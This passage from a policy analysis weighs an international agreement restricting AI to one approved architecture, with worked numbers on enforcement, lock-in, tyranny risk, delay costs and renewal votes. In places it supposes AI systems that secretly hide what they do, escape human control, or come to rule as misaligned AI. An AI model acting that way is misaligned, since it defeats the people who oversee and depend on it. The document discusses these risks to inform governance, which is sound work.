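The standard would be most likely to hold if only a few parties had to keep to it. Barnett thinks the United States and China could form the basis of an agreement and each bring in its allies, but that this would get harder if AI development spread to more countries. If each party independently had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all were still members after five years would be 60% with two parties and 8% with ten. The real decisions would not be independent, but the risk that at least one country leaves would still grow with the number able to do so.

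The agreement would also be easier to reach before one country had a commanding lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a government to accept limits more readily when it does not know who would win the race. Each member would want assurance that it would not be at a severe disadvantage if the agreement collapsed. Letting everyone keep improving the permitted design might help provide that assurance, though members would disagree about who had benefited most.

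Other members would have to detect violations early enough to stop them. If inspectors need six months to find a secret project and governments need another four to respond, they can stop a project that takes 12 months, but not one that better methods have shortened to eight. Members would therefore need good records of where advanced chips are, regular access to large data centres and a response agreed in advance. Barnett argues that steering AI development takes largely the same monitoring as stopping it, so allowing members to continue work on one design would not make inspection much easier.

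How long the standard could last depends mainly on how quickly forbidden systems get cheaper. At the rate Ho considers most likely, the computing cost of leaving the standard would fall by 99% in two years unless governments kept raising it. Large fines and close monitoring could make the standard last longer, perhaps several years, as long as dangerous projects still needed large data centres. To last for decades, the standard would probably also need strict limits on research into better methods, including research by AI. Without those limits, the permitted systems would have to become so useful that even the most powerful states saw little to gain from superintelligence.

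## What might be locked in by mistake?

If a standard lasted for decades, so would any mistakes its members made when they chose it. Members could be stuck with a bad design, or with a flaw that every AI system shares. The people who approve AI could gain power over everyone else. And humanity could permanently lose the benefits a safe superintelligence would have brought. These risks count against premise 5, which is that the lock-in would still be better than what would happen otherwise.

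### A bad design that costs too much to leave

Members would have to choose the architecture before anyone had much experience with it. They might pick a design that seems easy to supervise, then learn ten years later that its systems sometimes hide what they are doing. By then, hospitals, banks and power companies would depend on those systems. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about a hypothetical future in which AI has taken control of society's decisions, explains why people might not be able to go back. Removing AI from so many organisations would be expensive and complicated, and people might no longer have the skills to do the work themselves.

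Companies might keep using a dangerous design even after learning of its flaw. Suppose the flaw has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, which is worth about $400 billion today at a 5% discount rate. If switching to a safer design would cost $300 billion, the world should switch. But a company with a tenth of the systems would have to pay $30 billion to switch. If courts made it pay for only a quarter of the damage it caused, switching would save it just $10 billion in expected liability, so it would keep the dangerous design.

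An approved list of training methods, like the one in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, could also stop people from discovering a better design. After ten years, officials would know a great deal about the permitted design and very little about its rivals, so cautious ones would probably keep the permitted design. Familiarity gave light-water reactors a similar advantage over other reactor designs.

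*Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* (Williams, 2025) goes much further, claiming that the first kind of AI to become dominant, whether centralised or spread across many cooperating systems, will limit everything that comes later and make switching to the other kind practically impossible. This is still a hypothesis, which Williams supports with theory and proposes ways to test. Betamax and OSI show that a standard can lose despite having powerful backers.

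### One flaw in every system

If everyone uses the same design, everyone has the same weaknesses. If any given design had a 1% chance each year of failing completely, perhaps because hackers discovered a way into it, an economy that ran on one design would have that same chance of losing all its AI systems at once. If it ran on ten designs that failed independently, with a tenth of the systems on each, it would lose at least a tenth of them in almost 10% of years, but would practically never lose them all. The average loss would be the same, but a country can recover from a partial failure much more easily.

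A variety of designs would be a disadvantage if the flaw let an AI system escape human control. One escaped system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so ten designs that each had a 1% chance of escaping would be almost ten times as dangerous as one. Members who feared this most would do better to study a single design thoroughly.

Finnveden and colleagues say hacking is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. Some attacks might cause worldwide problems only if power were centralised. They suggest that an institution avoid a single point of failure by having several separate systems interpret its goals and settle any disagreement before it acts. Members of an agreement could similarly have several teams separately write software for the agreed architecture. That would catch one team's programming mistakes, but not a mistake in the architecture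 itself.

### Power over who may build AI

A body that approves AI designs can decide who may compete. It could delay a company it disliked or demand to see the company's secrets. As more of the economy came to depend on AI, more people would need the body's permission to do their work.

The political scientist Allison Stanger thinks AI companies already have too much of this kind of power. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), she points out that the same company often trains a model, owns the computers it runs on and sets the rules for using it. A customer who has spent months teaching the system about their work cannot take that history to a competitor. An agreed architecture could make this worse if one company owned essential parts of it.

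Government approval can be just as hard for the public to influence. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The National Security Agency chooses the models through a classified process, and a handful of companies received the detailed rules privately. Stanger compares this to China, where officials also review models before release and negotiate the real terms in private.

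In July, Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would test new models, modelled on the organisation through which Wall Street regulates itself. Models would eventually have to pass the tests before they could be released in the United States. Stanger considers this much better than improvised decisions but doubts that an industry can oversee itself. Her example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which received more than $200 million to review the company's decisions about what people could post. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the speech rules without consulting the board. A standards body with legal powers would be harder to ignore, but the companies that funded it might still push for rules that newcomers could not afford to follow.

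An international body would concentrate power differently. Scher and colleagues chose a two-member executive council for their treaty, made up of the United States and China, partly because an agreement is easier to adjust when few parties have to consent. Those two countries could change the rules for every other member.

### Could AI make an institution last for millions of years?

Governments and empires have always eventually changed or collapsed. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could make it possible to build one that lasts for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

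Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Its founders would eventually die, and their written rules would not cover everything. But the institution could store an AI that understood the founders' intentions and consult it whenever something new came up. It could keep copies of the AI in many places and compare them to correct errors. If each of five copies had an independent 1% chance of getting a piece of data wrong, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 times.

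The institution would also need workers who stayed loyal, since rulers often fall when soldiers or officials stop obeying them. AI systems could do those jobs, and the institution could test them in simulated crises and reset any whose goals had started to change. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this step, since nobody yet knows how to align AGI reliably. They think engineers could probably align the AI with enough time, because it would only need to be about as capable as a person and the institution could use slow, expensive methods. If the engineers failed, misaligned AI might end up ruling.

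Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. If it had no military or economic rival, it could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of about 6 to 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would bring the cost to between $292 and $14,600 a year.

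Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years by giving up growth and new technology. They argue that this is possible, but say much less about whether anyone would do it.

The argument by Finnveden and colleagues does not require superintelligence, so an agreed architecture that allowed human-level AI could be enough for lock-in. The architecture might even help a government stay in power. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant institution might have to prohibit all AI superior to its own, because an AI guard may not understand what a much more capable system is doing. An agreed architecture would already impose that limit.

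Aguirre's limits would give some protection because they exclude highly capable general systems that act without supervision. A government would still need human officers and officials, and some of them might refuse an order. However, Finnveden and colleagues think AI well below human level in some areas could be enough for extreme stability. A government might also exempt its own security services, who are the people most able to abuse AI, from the limits.

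### Would enforcement lead to tyranny?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that governments might build a strong control apparatus to enforce a pause, which could push the world towards totalitarianism. The pause could also move AI work into the military, where the public would know less about it and someone could use it in a coup.

Enforcement might be more intrusive than Aguirre's comparison of computing power to enriched uranium suggests. Uranium is mostly useful for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can track it without monitoring the people who use that electricity. AI chips can perform almost any calculation, so finding the forbidden ones may require inspectors to look into private projects and company secrets. The people in charge could also deny chips to their political opponents. These powers would be most dangerous in a country whose courts and elections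 were already weakening.

Advocates of restraint reply that governments already have this kind of power. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that states ban chemical weapons and limit nuclear ones without becoming totalitarian. It adds that a ban would apply to governments too, and that enforcement need not be very invasive if it starts while advanced AI still requires huge numbers of specialised chips.

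Scher and colleagues acknowledge that officials could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology. Scher and colleagues would limit abuse by defining officials' powers narrowly, making their work more transparent and having several countries share control. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* agrees that even an obedient superintelligence would probably end democracy unless people found a way to prevent it. But it also warns against locking in today's liberal democracy, because people could then never adopt a better system.

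These replies work better for a ban than for a shared architecture. Under a ban, no government gets the more powerful AI, but the systems permitted under a shared architecture keep improving, so a government that controlled approval would have better and better tools for surveillance. Even if enforcement started early, it might not stay mild for long, since inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers as methods improved.

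Whether the risk is worth taking depends on probabilities that nobody knows. If enforcement cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 4% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by 3 percentage points, someone who considered the two equally bad should support it. They should oppose it if the increase were 7 points.

### What would waiting cost?

The loss from delay could be enormous if superintelligence eventually helped people settle other star systems. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could be alive at a time. Every second of delay would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

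Bostrom concluded that this argument favors safety over speed, though it seems to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would waste only a tiny share of the time available, while extinction would waste all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since that is 1% of a billion years. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes this reasoning. The conclusion depends largely on how much moral weight someone gives to people who might never exist.

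A person who cares only about people alive today has more reason to hurry. Bostrom noted this in 2003, and the 2026 paper works out the consequences. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing, so Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In the simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching it immediately gives a longer average life than never launching it if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumption about ageing, and would be 33% if superintelligence extended the average from 40 years to only 60.

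A second model lets people wait while AI gets safer. If *p* is the risk from launching now and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, the best time to wait is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these waiting times:

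| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, waiting a year would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point, while about 2.5% of people would die of other causes. If the risk falls faster, waiting is worthwhile, but the risk soon becomes low enough to go ahead. The best wait is therefore longest when the risk falls at an intermediate rate. Bostrom also tries models in which people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives. In these, the best wait is often longer, but seldom decades.

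An agreed architecture could make waiting more or less attractive. Bostrom expects the fastest progress on safety to come just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore favours moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing briefly before using it widely. An architecture that kept developers well away from AGI would rule out that research. But if the permitted AI found treatments for ageing, a much longer wait could be acceptable. In one of Bostrom's examples, people expect age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, so a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does today.

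Bostrom doesn't present any of this as a complete case for hurrying. On the forum LessWrong, a critic complained that the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out almost every moral and practical problem, and that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people is one part of a plausible moral view and that he would not endorse it as the whole. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, and says it shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

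Many people who want a halt also think a permanent one would be terrible. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement says that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely result in catastrophe. Yet *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who wrote in 2022 that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI would be the worst catastrophe in history. Bensinger thinks waiting too long is a real risk, but a much smaller one than not waiting long enough.

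### Can members undo the barrier?

The best argument for waiting is that people can end a delay, but if they end it too early and everyone dies, nobody can correct the mistake. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that allows for a long halt partly because world leaders could shorten it if they later decided that was safe.

The delay is irreversible for people who die before it ends. The argument also assumes that later generations will be able and willing to end the delay. An oppressive government might be neither able nor willing, especially if the barrier protected it from rivals.

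Even well-meaning officials might keep putting off the decision. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who plans to enter cold water but always wants to wait another minute. The people in charge at any given time might also be fairly young and healthy, and could reasonably prefer to wait a few decades. By then, a new generation with the same preference would have replaced them. Competition would normally end such a delay, but a strong international agreement would remove the competition.

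Bostrom's comparison of different pauses shows the same trade-off. A leading company that pauses on its own can stop only until a competitor catches up, which at present would take only a few months, so its pause can hardly become permanent. A national moratorium can last longer. A worldwide prohibition with good inspections can last longest, but is also the most likely to become permanent because development could not continue elsewhere.

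The main difficulty with the shared-architecture strategy is that whatever keeps developers on the agreed architecture can also be hard to remove. If companies stay with the permitted design because they have trained everyone to use it, they will still have to pay for retraining after scientists declare another design safe.

Members can reduce this problem by relying more on legal penalties and less on switching costs. Suppose a developer would gain $50 billion from a forbidden design but faces a $60 billion barrier. If the barrier is all switching costs, even a safe version of the design remains unprofitable after the agreement is repealed. If $40 billion of the barrier is expected penalties, repeal leaves only $20 billion in switching costs, and the developer can profitably go ahead.

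A law can also punish a country for leaving alone while allowing all the members to leave together. A country's switching costs are the same whether it leaves alone or with the others, unless members agree to share them. But a barrier that relies mostly on law is closer to an ordinary ban, and a new government or a successful lobbying campaign could remove it before superintelligence was safe.

### Expiry dates and time-limited AI

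The simplest way to prevent a permanent mistake is to make the agreement expire unless members vote to renew it. Stanger recommends this for small AI systems that serve a particular community. A local historical society might give its AI a three-year charter and retire the AI unless the board renewed the charter. People who wanted to keep the system would then have to make the case for renewal.

An expiry date would greatly weaken an agreement to prevent superintelligence. A company would have little reason to break a five-year agreement in its fourth year, but plenty of reason to stockpile chips and prepare a design for the day it ended. Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively afterwards. If renewal had to be unanimous, any country that wanted to build superintelligence could end the agreement by voting no.

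Still, more countries might join an agreement they knew would end, as Dalrymple's game-theoretic model suggests. But renewal could become routine. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could begin by making itself stable for only a few decades, then gradually extend that period. An expiry date would do little to stop this if the same people always decided on renewal.

Dalrymple's time limits would apply to the AI systems, not the agreement. In a 2022 draft written under the name davidad, he suggested that the founding coalition might give the AI in charge a time limit of some number of decades. The coalition would weigh the harm of locking things in for that long against the time researchers needed to solve alignment more fully.

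This remedy weakens the plan little while the AI is running, because its designers can make the plan as strict as they want. When the AI stops, people have to decide whether to start another one. But the limit applies only to the AI, so it would not restore skills that people had lost or make a government give up power it had gained in the meantime. Dalrymple has since described the draft as largely outdated.

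### Conditions for lifting the limit

Members could agree to lift the limit once they had certain evidence, however long that took. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research is a strong field that has been solving problems for years, and until there is a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build it. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

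This would weaken the agreement less than an expiry date would, because developers could not simply wait for the agreement to end. But members could argue indefinitely about what counts as a consensus, and every extra condition would give someone another reason to refuse. If the agreement kept researchers from studying very advanced AI, it might also prevent them from collecting the evidence.

In Bostrom's models, a policy that responds to evidence does better than a fixed launch date, but a test might reveal little. In one model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe has an 80% chance of passing each test. If its risk stayed the same, it would pass three tests in a row about 51% of the time, while a system with a 10% risk would do so about 73% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two systems equally likely would be only 59% sure, after three passes, that they had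 the safer one.

### Several designs and divided control

Members could approve several designs so that they could switch if one turned out to be bad. Companies would keep more varied skills, and researchers could compare the designs in practice. But each additional design would weaken the agreement somewhat by offering another possible route to superintelligence and giving inspectors more to understand. Two or three well-studied designs might provide most of the benefit. They would have to differ in important ways, or they might all share the flaw that made people want to switch.

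Stanger would also divide control among many local institutions, such as public libraries, and let users move their history between providers. If every provider used a permitted design, these changes could weaken individual companies without weakening the agreement. But letting users take their history to a developer outside the agreement would make it easier to leave.

The same choice comes up when countries decide how to lift the limit. Suppose superintelligence is safe, and each of ten members independently has a 70% chance of recognising this. They will lift the limit only about 3% of the time if the vote has to be unanimous, but about 85% of the time if six votes are enough.

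But members can also wrongly judge an unsafe superintelligence to be safe. If each has a 30% chance of making this mistake, a rule requiring a unanimous vote would release it about once in 170,000 times. Requiring only six votes would raise the chance to about 5%. Requiring seven would cut it to about 1%, but members would then approve a safe superintelligence only 65% of the time.
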